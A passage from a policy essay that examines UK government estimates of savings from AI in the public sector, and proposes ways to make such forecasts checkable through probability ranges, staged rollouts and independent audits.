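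AI's generality strengthens the argument. Earlier tools did one job, and the work around it, which people still had to do, became the bottleneck. AI could do much of that work too, such as rewriting an old computer system, moving data between departments and training staff to use the result. If so, it would remove the causes of past shortfalls, and those shortfalls would be weak evidence of how AI will perform. On this view, the closest comparison is with hiring many capable people, not with any class of software projects.

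In the rebuilt estimate, the benefit from automation is about £33 billion, close to the official £36 billion, if scope is 70%, reach and unit value are both 90%, and AI saves 23% of working time. If only the time saved rises to 23% and the other terms stay at their midpoints, the benefit is £12 billion. Faster progress in the models would therefore justify the claim only if it also changed how many people use them and what becomes of the freed time.

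Those terms depend heavily on institutions. People in Britain typically have to register a death in person, and better software can't change that. The police still use a criminal records database introduced in 1974, and about 28% of central government systems are out of date. Half of the public sector's campaigns to recruit digital staff failed in 2024. AI may help with the outdated systems and the shortage of staff, but somebody still has to approve the work, pay for it and accept the risk when a payment system changes.

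Like AI, electricity had many uses and improved quickly. The economist Paul David showed that American factories needed about four decades after the first power stations to get most of the benefit, because they had to replace buildings laid out around a single steam engine. AI needs no new buildings and could spread much faster, but an organisation's rules and job descriptions may be almost as hard to replace.

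For 2030, the record of past technologies probably still deserves most of the weight, because public bodies have already set many of the budgets and signed many of the contracts that will shape what they use by then. For 2040, it deserves much less. The best evidence on whether the old reference classes still apply will come from reach and unit value. The classes are becoming obsolete if organisations with better models also use them for more of their work and produce more with the time they save, but they still apply if gains on individual tasks keep growing while output barely moves.

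### Making claims checkable

The Tony Blair Institute's forecast is more ambitious than the rebuilt estimate but much easier to check than the official one. The institute predicts net savings of £10 billion a year by the end of this Parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next, if the government uses the saved time to reduce its workforce. It gives two dates and a condition and allows for costs, but it doesn't give a probability.

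The £45 billion estimate could be restated as a forecast that can be checked. For example, if departments receive a stated amount of new money by 2027, there is an 80% chance that AI and online services will save between £3 billion and £20 billion in 2030–31, compared with staffing and service levels recorded before those services were introduced. The forecast would include a separate figure for cash-releasing savings and name the body that will measure the result.

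A single miss wouldn't refute an 80% range, since about one in five such ranges should miss. But if a forecaster publishes 20 of them, about 16 should contain the actual result, and if only eight do, the forecaster is badly overconfident.

At present an auditor would struggle to check either the costs or the benefits of government digital projects. The government told MPs in October 2026 that its financial systems can't produce annual figures for spending on digital transformation, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The Institute for Government, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, asks ministers to show where their reported savings came from. The government's framework for estimating digital benefits explicitly leaves out how to track them afterwards.

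Departments could make the audit easier by introducing a tool in stages. If a department gives it to a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the rest, the difference between the two halves measures the average gain, counting people who never use it. The department loses little by this if it couldn't have supplied every office at once anyway.

Someone other than the forecaster should measure the benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester want independent audits, and rewards or penalties for forecasters based on their accuracy. The penalties must apply to low estimates as well as high ones, because a forecaster who loses money only when benefits fall short will forecast smaller benefits.

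Auditors also need the original calculation in a form that still works, unlike the model behind the 1984 airbag forecast. The Government Digital Service has put its method for scoring job descriptions online for other departments to use, so auditors should be able to repeat at least that part of its newer estimate.
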